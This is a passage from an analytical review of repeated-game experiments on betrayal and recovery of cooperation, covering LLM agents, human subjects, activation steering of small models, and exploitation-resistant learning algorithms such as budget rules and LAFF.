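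The last column of this table gives the highest average payoff a player can reach at the cooperation rate reported in their paper, counting 3 points for each cooperative move and 5 for each defection. The paper does not include this column.

| Player and opponent | Rounds to adapt | Cooperation rate | Reported payoff | Highest possible payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, fixed strategy | 3.2 | 78.5% | 4.12 | 3.43 |
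| People, one switch | 5.4 | 62.3% | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Model, fixed strategy | 2.1 | 81.4% | 4.25 | 3.37 |
| Model, one switch | 3.7 | 66.8% | 4.01 | 3.66 |

If the reported figures are correct, the model adapted to a switch 1.7 rounds sooner than people did. But all four payoffs are higher than the cooperation rates allow, unless the payoffs cover different rounds or use a different scale.

Singh and colleagues also contradict themselves about the result. They write in the abstract that language models rival or surpass people at adapting, but in the introduction they describe the models as slower and worse. They conclude that people maintained more cooperation after the switch, but in their table the model cooperated more often than people did in both comparable conditions.

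Their measure of adaptation, the number of rounds a player takes to "recover" after the switch, is also a problem. They describe some strategies as recovering when cooperation returns to its earlier level. That makes sense if the partner has started to cooperate, but if the partner has started to defect, a player that quickly returns to its old level of cooperation has failed to protect itself.

When the opponent switched from cooperation to defection, the models' cooperation rate immediately dropped by about 20% and then slowly rose. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a model learning that defection has become the best move, but a model that had learned this would have cooperated less over time. If the new opponent defected in every round, the model scored one point less each time it cooperated than it would have by defecting.

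Singh and colleagues also plotted what happened when an opponent switched from defection to cooperation, but they discuss only switches that began with cooperation. Their experiment is close to the right design for measuring how quickly models respond to both betrayal and reform. To make the results usable, they would need to name the models and report how many times the opponent defected before a model stopped cooperating, and how many times it cooperated before a model cooperated again.

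### A betrayal, an apology and a fitted trust value

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested a betrayal and a reform in the same game, using Google's Gemini Pro. They cite the February 2026 documentation for version 3.1, the newest model in any of these experiments. Two firms each choose how much to produce, and each firm's profit is its own output times the difference between 15 and the total output. Producing more can raise a firm's own profit but lowers the other's.

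| Agent's output | Opponent's output | Agent's profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3.75 | 5.625 | 21.1 | 31.6 |

Producing 3.75 corresponds to cooperation. If both firms consider only their own profit in the current round, each ends up producing 5. The most profitable reply to a firm that produces 3.75 is to produce 5.625, which corresponds to defecting on a cooperator.

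In Yao and colleagues' experiment, both agents started with an output of 5 and gradually reduced it, reaching 3.75 in round 5. In round 6, the researchers forced the opponent's output up to 5.625, and the other agent produced 5. In round 7, they cut the opponent's output to 2.5 as an apology, and the other agent returned to 3.75. They call these responses retaliation and forgiveness, and report that the agent's trust fell to 0 and then returned to 1.

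They did not observe trust directly. They calculated it from the outputs by assuming that the agent maximises a mixture of its own profit, the other firm's profit and a penalty for producing different amounts. For two firms, the condition for the best output is

15 − 2*x* − *y* − *θy* − *γ*(*x* − *y*) = 0,

where *x* is the agent's output, *y* is the opponent's, *θ* is the weight on the opponent's profit and *γ* is the weight on equal output. Yao and colleagues use *θ* as their measure of trust.

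With the outputs from round 6, the equation reduces to *γ* = 1 + 9*θ*, which can't determine both *γ* and trust (*θ*). Yao and colleagues assume that trust had fallen to 0 and conclude that *γ* was 1. But *θ* = 1 and *γ* = 10 fit the same move exactly, so the data don't show that trust fell.

The values for round 7 don't fit even with this freedom. Yao and colleagues report a *θ* of 1 and a *γ* of 0, but when the opponent produces 2.5, those values predict that the agent will produce 5, not the 3.75 it actually produced. They would fit if the opponent had also produced 3.75.

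Yao and colleagues also use the agents' written reasoning and the fitted values to propose a rule for how trust changes from round to round. The rule multiplies trust by the share of rounds remaining, so it can't produce a trust of 1 in round 7 either. It has no term for earlier trust, so trust recovers as soon as the opponent stops overproducing, however long the betrayal lasted. This is an assumption, because the experiment included only one round of betrayal.

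The moves are more informative than the trust values. The agent could have raised its output from 3.75 to 5 purely for profit, since this increased its profit from 21.1 to 21.9 against an opponent producing 5.625. Returning to 3.75 is better evidence of restraint. If the agent expected the opponent to stay at 2.5, it could have produced 6.25 and earned 39.1, but it accepted 32.8.

This restraint may have come from the prompt. Yao and colleagues also ran a game in which agents bid for a shared resource, and they told those agents to match low bids and punish exploitation in the next round. If the firms had similar instructions, the agent was following the researchers' strategy.

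The timing is also unclear. The two firms choose at the same time, so the agent could not have seen the betrayal before choosing in round 6. In their other calculations, Yao and colleagues compare each output with the opponent's previous one, which suggests the "retaliation" came one round later than their description implies.

A single run also can't show how much a model's behavior varies from game to game. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) simulated 250 games between Mixtral 8x7B and opponents that moved at random. Even with the same prompt and a low randomness setting, Mixtral's behavior against opponents that never defected ranged from defecting in more than 60% of rounds in some games to almost never defecting in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro is newer than Mixtral, so it may be more consistent, but Yao and colleagues would need repeated runs to show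 this.

Their trace therefore shows that one agent could return to cooperation after a single bad round. That round came after only one in which both firms had produced 3.75, so there was no long record of cooperation that might have slowed the agent's response.

### Retaliation and the first defection

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how five small open models responded to exploitation over many more games. Two, from the Llama and Gemma families, were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests. The other three were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

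Each model played 30-round games against four strategies that respond to its moves, two generous and two extortionate. Jung and colleagues compared how often the model cooperated after mutual cooperation with how often it cooperated after the opponent had exploited it. Tit-for-tat would show a drop of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Type | Drop in cooperation after exploitation, in percentage points |
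|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 47 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | 14 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −28 |

Qwen cooperated in at most 7% of rounds after being exploited. Llama cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which suggests that a delayed defector could exploit it for a long time. Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant and the reasoning models as focused on short-term gains. The individual scores don't fully fit this division, since Olmo reacted less to exploitation than Gemma did.

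A large drop in cooperation protects a model against a script that keeps defecting, but it can lower the model's score against an opponent that responds to its moves. The two extortionate strategies always begin by defecting and never cooperate after a round of mutual defection, so a model that answers defection with defection stays at 1 point per round. Jung and colleagues found that the reasoning models' results clustered near this score. In the long run, a player that always cooperated would average 1.91 points per round against the stronger extorter and 2.54 against the milder one. Llama can therefore earn more against these opponents by complying, although the same compliance would leave it open to a delayed defector.

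Qwen's written reasoning helps explain its defections. In one round, it estimated that its opponent cooperated half the time, calculated an expected payoff of 3 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, and defected. This reasoning is correct against an opponent whose moves are fixed in advance, but it ignores how Qwen's move affects what a responsive opponent does next.

Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, Qwen's cooperation rate was 80 percentage points higher with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, up from 53 points without it. The drop in Qwen's cooperation after it was exploited hardly changed, at 91 points, so Qwen became better at sustaining cooperation without becoming slower to retaliate. The reminder had little effect on Llama.

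In a separate experiment, Jung and colleagues recorded when models first defected. Each group had five copies of the same model, and each pair played a match of exactly ten rounds. The copies could see moves from earlier matches but not who had made them. In some groups, the prompt told two of the five to forgive occasional defections and not to defect near the end. Jung and colleagues call these copies resilient cooperators.

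When resilient cooperators were present, the ordinary copies of the reasoning models first defected about 0.6 rounds later, while those of the instruction-tuned models first defected about 1.4 rounds earlier. Nearly all of the change in the instruction-tuned models came from Gemma, which first defected 2.9 rounds earlier, while Llama's timing stayed the same. Gemma may have exploited the more forgiving copies, but these averages don't show which partners it defected against.

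The resilient cooperators also changed their behaviour, first defecting earlier than they did in groups where all five copies had the cooperative prompt. The difference ranged from 1.0 round for Qwen to 6.5 rounds for Gemma. Models instructed to forgive therefore still responded to how others played.

Jung and colleagues report that the models didn't always follow the human pattern of cooperating until near the end. Some defected early at random or switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. The round of the first defection is therefore a poor sign of planned betrayal. Jung and colleagues recorded a match with no defection as round 11. Under that rule, a model that defected at random in 10% of rounds would have an average first defection near round 7.

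### Do early games full of defection lower later cooperation?

A model might also bring low expectations into a new game. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested a series of games meant to teach cooperation. Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 played a two-player, three-round prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, then a short game of contributing to a common pot. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson based on the record of play, and this lesson was added to the next prompt.

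The final game lasted ten rounds. In every round, the four players each received 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a pot, which grew by 60% before they shared it equally. They could then spend tokens to punish one another, and each token spent removed three from the target.

| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff in tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| The short contribution game only | 199.0 |
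| All three games in random order | 182.0 |
| All three games in the planned order | 153.6 |
| All three games, with neutral advice instead of the lessons | 251.1 |

Madmoun and Lahlou report that the full series of lessons reduced payoffs by 27.4% compared with no preparation. They attribute this to "learned pessimism", in which a model concludes from the short games that cooperation will fail in the longer one. They found this pattern in 62% of the reasoning they examined from players given the full series, compared with under 5% from players given neutral advice.

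However, lower payoffs don't necessarily mean less cooperation. If nobody contributes or punishes, each player finishes with 200 tokens. Contributions can only raise the group's average, so an average of 153.6 means punishment cost players at least 46.4 tokens each on average. Each token spent on punishment costs the group four in total, so players spent an average of at least 11.6 tokens each on it.

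In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, when players could send one-word messages before choosing, contributions in the same kind of final game rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5.

They do report that contributions fell faster in groups that had gone through the series of games, which is more direct evidence of reduced cooperation. But their table of cooperation rates is hard to interpret because it lists 0% for both the full lessons and neutral advice, although players could not have averaged 251.1 tokens without contributing at least 85 of their 200 tokens each.

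Madmoun and Lahlou conclude from the neutral-advice test that the lessons caused the damage, not the games. Their procedure supports the claim about the lessons better than the claim about the games. As they describe it, only the written lesson passed from one game to the next, so a model given neutral advice had no record of the earlier defections that could have made it pessimistic.

The study shows that a discouraging summary can harm later play. It doesn't test whether a model becomes less cooperative after seeing a partner defect many times, and it includes no partner that reforms. Still, an agent that keeps written notes instead of the full history could have a similar problem. If it notes that a partner can't be trusted, it may keep defecting after the partner has changed, unless it revises the note.

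### Changing the model from inside

The experiments so far changed what the model read, but Chojnacki also changed its internal activity while it was choosing a move. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates this activity into thousands of features, some of which respond mainly to one theme. Researchers then steer the model by adding a feature to the activity or subtracting it, which push the model in opposite directions.

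Chojnacki gave three small models, Gemma-2B, Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, scripted histories of three rounds and measured each model's probability of defecting in the fourth. The tests covered all 64 possible histories. The prompt called cooperation "green" and defection "blue".

Adding a feature related to sacrifice brought Gemma-2B's average probability of defection to 22%, and subtracting it brought the probability to 69%. For Llama3-8B, adding a feature related to good and bad faith brought the probability to 47%, and subtracting it brought it to 75%. Chojnacki describes the Llama3-8B result as a 28-point reduction in defection, but that is the difference between adding the feature and subtracting it. Without either change, Llama3-8B defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature reduced defection by about 23 points.

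A feature that responds to mentions of trust had almost no effect on defection. The defection rate was 47% when Chojnacki added the feature and 50% when Chojnacki subtracted it. The feature also wasn't active when the model read the game prompt. A feature's label therefore doesn't show that it works like a trust variable.

Features for the words "green" and "blue" also had large effects. Chojnacki treats this as a check that steering works, but some other features may also influence the model's choice of word more than its willingness to cooperate. Swapping the two colours in the prompt would help distinguish the two effects.

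An operator steers a model by directly changing its internal activity. An opponent can't do this and can influence the model only through its own moves, which become part of the history in the prompt. A long run of cooperation might strengthen a good-faith feature and make a later betrayal more profitable. Chojnacki's experiment shows that changing the feature changes the model's move, but it doesn't test whether an opponent's moves can change the feature.

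The 64 histories include partners that cooperated twice and then defected, and others that defected twice and then cooperated. Comparing the model's responses to them would be a small test of both kinds of switch. Chojnacki instead groups the results by number of defections, so a partner that defected only in the first round is in the same group as one that defected only in the third.

Steering could still make the model easier to exploit. The good-faith feature changed the probability of defection in nearly the same direction after every history, including those in which the partner had defected all three times. Strengthening the feature to help the model forgive a reformed partner would therefore probably also make it slower to stop cooperating with a betrayer.

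## What do experiments with people show about early and late betrayal?

In a 1967 experiment by Komorita and Mechling, *Betrayal and reconciliation in a two-person game*, people played against a programmed partner that defected twice. They took longer to return to mutual cooperation if the betrayal came early, according to Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*. Harford and Solomon (1967), in *"Reformed sinner" and "lapsed saint" strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, tested people against two kinds of partner whose names suggest a delayed cooperator and a delayed defector.

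### Two defections at different times

Lount and colleagues tested the effect of timing in two experiments, with 138 and 108 students. Each student played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program presented as another player. The program defected in rounds 1 and 2, in rounds 6 and 7, in rounds 11 and 12, or never. After its two defections, it cooperated for 30 rounds, whatever the student did. After 20 of those rounds, the students learned that ten remained. The table shows how often they cooperated in those last ten.

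| Rounds in which the partner defected | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |
| None | 88% | 83% |

In both experiments, students cooperated significantly less when their partner betrayed them at the start than when the partner did so in rounds 11 and 12. In most groups, cooperation settled at a fairly high level after the partner had cooperated about five times.

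The partner that defected in the first two rounds was a delayed cooperator with a very short bad phase. The partners that defected later went back to cooperating, so they weren't delayed defectors. The experiments therefore measure how people recover from a late betrayal, but not how well they protect themselves against one that continues.

Individuals also responded very differently, which the averages don't show. In the second experiment, the opening-betrayal group cooperated in 61% of the last ten rounds, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation with that average is 49 points, which would occur only if 61% of the students cooperated in every round and the rest in none. After the opening betrayal, most students therefore seem to have ended up cooperating almost all the time, and a large minority hardly at all.

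That minority may have distrusted the partner or been exploiting it. The program kept cooperating even with students who defected, so defecting earned more in every round. A student who retaliated after an opening betrayal could have discovered this early.

### Do people just count good and bad moves?

By the start of the last ten rounds, the partner that defected at the beginning had cooperated in 20 of 22 rounds, or 91%. The partner that defected in rounds 11 and 12 had cooperated in 30 of 32, or 94%. An agent with a running average would trust the two almost equally. So would an agent with an exponential average that starts at 0.5 and has a rate of 0.1, with trust of 0.93 and 0.96. Yet the students' cooperation rates with the two partners differed by 23 points in one experiment and 25 in the other. The students behaved as if the opening rounds counted for more than later ones, which is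 the opposite of how a forgetting factor weights them.

Lount and colleagues explain this as a primacy effect, in which first impressions persist despite later evidence. In the second experiment, they asked students to rate the partner immediately after the betrayal. These ratings statistically accounted for the effect of timing on later cooperation, but anger did not. However, when the students gave these ratings, one group had seen only defections and another had seen ten cooperative moves first. A low rating could therefore reflect either a lasting impression or just the evidence so far.

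The students who were betrayed later had also earned the rewards of mutual cooperation for several rounds. This could have made them more willing to cooperate again, even if they did not judge their partner's character. Compte's memoryless Q-learners, which form no impression of their partner, also recovered more easily from a lapse than from a bad start.

### When a reformed partner did better than a steady one

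Students whose partner defected in rounds 11 and 12 cooperated slightly more in the last ten rounds than those whose partner never defected. The difference was not significant in either experiment alone. When Lount and colleagues combined the two experiments, it was significant in the first eight of those ten rounds (*p* = 0.04). They suggest that people have a reason to be careful with a partner who has shown it can defect.

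In the last round, however, students who had been betrayed at any point cooperated less than those who hadn't (*p* = 0.04). In the first experiment, 62% of students with a steady partner cooperated in that round, compared with 49% after a late betrayal and 53% after one at the start. Lount and colleagues treat last-round cooperation as the clearest sign of trust, because nobody can retaliate afterwards.

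Both *p*-values match one-sided tests, which are appropriate only when researchers predict the direction of a result in advance, but Lount and colleagues describe the results as unpredicted. Two-sided tests would give about 0.09 for the extra cooperation and 0.08 for the drop at the end, so the evidence for both is weak.

The students' ratings at the end of the first experiment give stronger evidence that cooperation does not always reflect trust. On a seven-point scale, students gave the steady partner 6.28 for trustworthiness and the late betrayer 5.07, though they had cooperated with both at about the same rate. Someone who expects future benefits can cooperate with a partner they don't fully trust. Yao and colleagues' method of calculating a language model's trust from its moves would not detect this difference.

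An earlier experiment suggests that later betrayals can do more harm. According to Lount and colleagues, Bottom and colleagues (2002) used an initially cooperative partner that defected twice after about 5 or 15 rounds, and found stronger negative emotions and less cooperation after the later betrayal. They didn't test a betrayal in the first round, so an opening betrayal could still be especially harmful even if a long good phase can make a betrayal more upsetting. But the two studies disagree about whether a betrayal after five good rounds does more damage than one after ten or fifteen.

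### Recovery with and without a lie

A bad start did less lasting harm in *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006). In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. All 262 participants faced a scripted partner that returned nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in rounds 3 to 7. Even when participants kept the money, they saw what the partner would have returned. They knew there would be at least seven rounds, and heard before round 7 that it would be the last.

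Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a false promise to return $12. Before round 3, some received a promise to return $9 in every round, some an apology, some both, and the rest neither. The table gives the share who passed the money, which can be calculated from the reported earnings because each pass adds $12 to the pair's total.

| Message before round 3 | No earlier lie, rounds 3–6 | No earlier lie, long run | After lies, rounds 3–6 | After lies, long run |
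|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 89% | 36% | 52% |
| Promise | 86% | 90% | 47% | 60% |
| Apology | 62% | 92% | 39% | 58% |
| Both | 79% | 86% | 50% | 73% |

Without an earlier lie, a promise sped up recovery. It raised the share who passed in round 3 by 58 percentage points, but by round 6 the difference had shrunk to 7 points. After lies, a promise raised the share who passed in round 3 by only about 7 points. The apology alone made no significant difference in either case.

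Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that consistent good behaviour can restore trust, but that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. Their data don't establish "never", because the long-run figures come from a curve fitted to a seven-round game, and participants choosing in round 6 had seen only three honest returns. The 36-point gap between deceived and undeceived participants in that round is well supported. The estimated long-run gap of 37 points is much less certain, with a standard error of 17 points.

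The lies also led people to pass more often in the early rounds, and so to lose $6 more often. Among participants who received no promise or apology, those who were lied to passed in 71% of the first two rounds, compared with 45% of the others. The lasting damage could come from the lie, the extra losses, or both. Participants who passed more in the early rounds tended to recover faster, which is evidence against the losses as an explanation, but this may be only because trusting people pass more throughout.

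Even for the undeceived participants, the experiment had no comparison group whose partner was honest from the start. Many people started passing again, but the experiment can't show whether their trust was as high as it would have been without the betrayal.

### Why recovery was more complete in the trust game

The incentives may explain much of the difference between these results. In the trust game, passing to a partner that returns $9 earns more than keeping the $6, so anyone confident that the partner has reformed has a selfish reason to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a student equally confident that the program would keep cooperating could earn more by defecting. Low cooperation is therefore better evidence of distrust in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma.

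People also regained trust faster than some simple rules would. Suppose an agent cares only about its own payoff in the current round and estimates the chance of an honest return from the share of honest rounds so far. It passes only if that share is at least two thirds, the point at which the expected return from passing (9 × 2/3) equals the 6 it could keep. After two dishonest rounds it needs to see four honest ones, so it would keep its money until round 7. Undeceived participants passed more than half the time in rounds 3 to 6, even with no promise or apology.

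The design made recovery easier because participants could watch the partner reform without risking any money. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that in many settings a person who withdraws never learns how the other would have behaved. A Q-learner that stops cooperating has a similar problem, because it updates only the value of the action it takes.

The students in Lount and colleagues' experiments had also read a text about the benefits of cooperation before playing. This text led them to expect cooperation, which could have made an opening defection more damaging. Lount and colleagues excluded the 34 people who defected in the first round, or immediately before or during the betrayal. Their results therefore describe people who were willing to cooperate at first, and may not apply to those who start out suspicious.

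### What people believe about their partner

Whether people start cooperating can depend on what they expect of their partner. Lount and colleagues cite work by Kelley and Stahelski (1970) showing that people who are willing to cooperate typically defect if they don't trust their partner. In an earlier experiment by Kelley and colleagues (1962), which used a simpler game, 26 pairs reached a high level of cooperation and eight did not. Of the 26 successful pairs, 21 reported having assumed that their partner would repeat moves that brought good results and vary moves that brought bad ones, compared with two of the other eight. A partner who behaved this way would be playing a strategy much like win-stay lose-shift. Because the players reported this assumption after the game, successful cooperation may have shaped what they remembered believing.

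O'Grady (1970), in *Attribution of Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reports a test of whether people respond to a partner's strategy, in which 120 people played 150 rounds against a simulated partner. They cooperated more when the partner's moves depended on their own, and the difference grew when the partner followed its strategy more consistently. This suggests that a reformed partner who reciprocates might win back more cooperation than the unconditional cooperator in Lount and colleagues' experiments.

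People can also misread unconditional kindness. O'Grady describes an experiment by Shure and colleagues (1965) in which a simulated pacifist always let the other player go first and never retaliated. When it explained its intentions, some players stopped dominating it. Others kept dominating it and said they thought it was trying to embarrass or deceive them. A partner that starts cooperating after defecting may need to overcome the same suspicion.

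### A partner whose strategy is known

To remove this uncertainty, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told people that they were playing against a computer programmed to use grim trigger. Participants only had to work out the best reply, with no need to guess their partner's intentions or worry about its welfare.

With the standard payoffs and a 75% chance of another round, a player who always cooperates against a grim trigger partner earns an expected 12 points, and one who always defects earns 8. Cooperating for three rounds and then defecting for good earns about 10.3. Because the chance of another round never changes, a player who does better by cooperating now will also do better by cooperating later. So delayed betrayal is never the best plan against this partner, whatever that chance is. It would earn more only if the player knew when the game would end.

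Only 1% to 3% of participants played exactly as this kind of reasoning predicts in every game, and 3% to 8% did so at least 95% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) varied the chance of another round, which determined whether cooperating could be the best reply. They classified each player's choices in each game as optimal, leaning towards cooperation, leaning against it, strategically mistaken or other.

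A perfect record is a strict test because a single mistake fails it. But the result suggests that distrust doesn't explain every failure to cooperate, since people can know exactly how their partner will respond and still choose badly. The experiment can't show how people would treat a reformed partner, because a partner playing grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection.

### Which findings might not apply to learning programs

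The primacy effect depends on a player's starting expectations or values. People often expect a stranger to cooperate, so an opening defection can feel like a betrayal. A program's starting trust or action values come from its designer or its training. A trust agent that starts with a trust level of 0.5 and a Q-learner that starts with a low value for cooperating may respond differently to the same two defections.

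In one of O'Grady's smaller experiments, men cooperated more when they thought their partner was human than when they thought it was a machine. A learner that sees only moves and payoffs can't make this distinction, though a language model could if the prompt described its partner. Promises and lies can affect only an agent that can read messages and compare them with what happened later.

For some learners, cooperation in the last round isn't a useful measure of trust. The Q-learners in *Defection at First Sight*, for example, couldn't tell how many rounds were left, so they couldn't treat the final round differently.

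The good phases in these experiments were also short. Students saw at most ten cooperative moves before a betrayal in Lount and colleagues' experiments, and about fifteen in Bottom and colleagues' experiment. The partners stopped defecting after two rounds, so these experiments don't show whether a longer good phase makes people easier to exploit, as it does with a running-average agent.

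## Can a learner be safe against late defection and still open to late cooperation?

An agent that cooperates risks a defection in the same round, because both players choose at once, and it cannot retaliate against a defection in the last round. No learning rule removes these two risks, so a designer can only limit how much the agent loses to them.

With the standard payoffs, one late defection loses an agent few points. An agent that cooperates for 100 rounds with a partner that defects only in the last one earns 297 points. It would have earned 298 by defecting in that round too, and 100 if both players had defected throughout. A partner that knows when the game will end and reasons backwards from the last round does more harm, because it defects from the start. Liu and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Benoit and Krishna which shows that the same reasoning applies to any game of known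 length in which a single round has only one equilibrium. The guarantees below therefore either cover only a minimum payoff or concern averages over games so long that the final rounds barely affect them.

### Risking only what the partner has given

One way to limit losses comes from research on games like poker. In *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012), the agent risks only what its opponent has already given away through mistakes. It keeps a running total of these gifts and plays safely until the total covers the most it could lose by trying something riskier. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that an agent couldn't exploit a weak opponent without endangering its own guaranteed payoff, but they later disproved this.

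Wins that come from luck don't count toward the budget. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A player that chooses at random wins half the time whatever the opponent does, so a win adds nothing to its budget.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, but the same accounting works in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the budget starts at 0, and after each round the agent adds its payoff minus its security level of 1. Mutual cooperation adds 2, defecting on a cooperator adds 4, mutual defection adds nothing, and cooperating with a defector subtracts 1. If the agent cooperates only when the budget is at least 1, the budget never falls below zero, so the agent never averages less than 1 point per round.

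The table shows an agent's budget as it plays against each of the two ten-round scripts that switch in round six. The agent cooperates whenever its budget allows.

| Opponent | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 6 | After round 10 | Agent's total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed defector | 4 | 12 | 11 | 7 | 17 |
| Delayed cooperator | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 22 |

When the partner defects first, the agent defects too and its budget stays at zero. However long the partner has defected, the agent can therefore cooperate after a single cooperative move from the partner. The running-average agent would have needed as many cooperative moves as it had seen defections.

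A long cooperative phase leaves the agent more exposed. After 100 cooperative rounds the budget is 202, enough for the agent to be betrayed 202 times in a row. The designer can prevent this by capping the budget. With a cap of 5, the agent loses at most 5 points after the switch, however long the cooperative phase lasted. The guarantee still holds because the cap only makes the agent more cautious.

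Two agents that both start with a budget of zero never cooperate, because neither has enough budget to make the first offer. Giving one of them an initial allowance of 1 point lets it make that offer. The offer earns the other agent 5 points, which is enough for it to cooperate in turn, and by the third round both have enough budget to cooperate. However, the agent with the allowance may finish 1 point below its security level.

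Jeary and Turrini also describe an earlier rule by McCracken and Bowling that adds a shrinking amount to the budget in every round. If the amount is 1/*t* in round *t*, an agent facing a constant defector can cooperate in rounds 1, 4, 11, 31, 83, 227 and 616 of a 1,000-round game. It loses 7 points in total, an average of 0.007 per round. In an endless game the total loss grows without limit, although the average loss approaches zero. Jeary and Turrini regard this as the rule's main weakness, since they want a guarantee for games of finite length.

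How much risk an agent should accept depends on how much it trusts its prediction of the opponent. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates this trade-off exactly for matching pennies, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. An agent that fully trusts its prediction does as well as the best reply if the prediction is right, but scores 2 points less if it is wrong. An agent that ignores the prediction and plays at random scores 1 point less than the best reply either way. For any strategy, the shortfalls in the two cases add up to at least 2, so neither agent could reduce one without increasing the other. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini study a similar choice in games that are not zero-sum. Their agent weighs its confidence in the prediction against a safety margin, which sets how much risk it will tolerate.

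Tit-for-tat needs no budget to be safe in this sense. A partner must return to cooperation before it can betray tit-for-tat a second time, and tit-for-tat earns 5 in that round. It therefore never finishes more than 1 point below its security level. A budget is more useful for lenient rules such as generous tit-for-tat, which would otherwise keep forgiving a constant defector forever.

However, an agent can earn its security level and still be badly exploited. Once the budget agent has a few points in reserve, a partner can repeatedly cooperate for one round and defect for the next two. The agent's budget gains 2 points and loses 2 in each cycle, so the agent keeps cooperating. It averages 1 point per round while the partner averages 4.33. Capping the budget at 5 doesn't prevent this. In a zero-sum game, the partner would lose points whenever it added to the agent's budget, but here it earns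 3 points each time.

### Making exploitation unprofitable

In *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) therefore also limit what an exploiter can earn. They designed their algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), to do well against three classes of opponent.

- A bounded-memory player chooses its moves from the last few rounds by a rule that never changes, and every move has some chance of occurring.
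- A follower learns the best reply once the agent's own behaviour settles down, as long as that reply pays enough to meet the follower's standard of fairness.
- An adversarial player may do anything.

LAFF compares its payoff with a different target for each class of opponent. Against a bounded-memory player, the target is the best average payoff that any strategy could earn, while against an adversarial player it is only the security level. Against a follower, the target depends on how good a deal the follower insists on.

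The fair deal is the one that gives the worse-off player the largest possible gain over its security level. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual cooperation. To enforce it, LAFF must take away more than the partner gained by defecting. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so LAFF punishes for two and cooperates only if the partner cooperated in both of the last two rounds.

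LAFF can also demand a one-sided deal in which the partner always cooperates while LAFF sometimes defects. If the players remember ten rounds, LAFF can defect in almost 60% of rounds and the partner still does slightly better by accepting the deal than by refusing it. The partner gets just over 1.2 points per round and LAFF gets just under 4.2.

LAFF works through six stages and never returns to an earlier one. It moves on only when its average payoff in the current stage falls clearly below that stage's target, and the margin it allows shrinks as the stage goes on. These are the targets with the standard payoffs and a ten-round memory.

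| Stage | What LAFF does | Target average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learns the best reply by Q-learning | Just under 4.2 |
| 2 | Demands the one-sided deal | Just under 4.2 |
| 3 | Learns the best reply | 3 |
| 4 | Enforces the fair deal | 3 |
| 5 | Learns the best reply | 1 |
| 6 | Plays the strategy that guarantees its security level | None |

The stages in which LAFF learns a best reply could reward a bully, because the best reply to a stubborn exploiter is often to give in. During these stages, LAFF therefore also checks its average payoff against a fairness threshold and enforces the fair deal if the average is too low. The last stage has a similar check, based on how much the partner earns.

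DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's average shortfall from the right target approaches zero as the game gets longer. The theorem excludes opponents that hold LAFF below its fairness threshold or earn about their fair share or more while LAFF plays safe. DiGiovanni and Tewari also prove that a player with bounded memory that keeps LAFF below the threshold can't average more than its own share of the fair deal in the long run.

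DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each, with payoffs between 0 and 1. An exploiter named Bully averaged 0.91 against an ordinary Q-learner but only 0.61 against LAFF. Punishing Bully also lowered LAFF's own payoff, which averaged 0.49 in those games compared with the Q-learner's 0.63. In three of the games, LAFF's shortfall against some harmless opponents kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They suggest that the tests for changing stage were hard to tune and that the games may have been too short.

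None of the opponents in these tests changed strategies on a schedule. A delayed defector or cooperator changes its rule during the game, so it isn't a bounded-memory player, and the theorem guarantees LAFF only its security level on average against either one.

We can still work out roughly what LAFF would do. Suppose a partner reciprocates for a long time, LAFF learns to cooperate with it in stage 3, and the partner then starts defecting. The fairness check uses the average over the whole stage, with a margin that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of rounds, so the number of betrayals that fit within the margin grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the length of the cooperative phase. If that phase were 1,000 times as long, the check could miss about 100 times as many betrayals, though the Q-learner may respond sooner.

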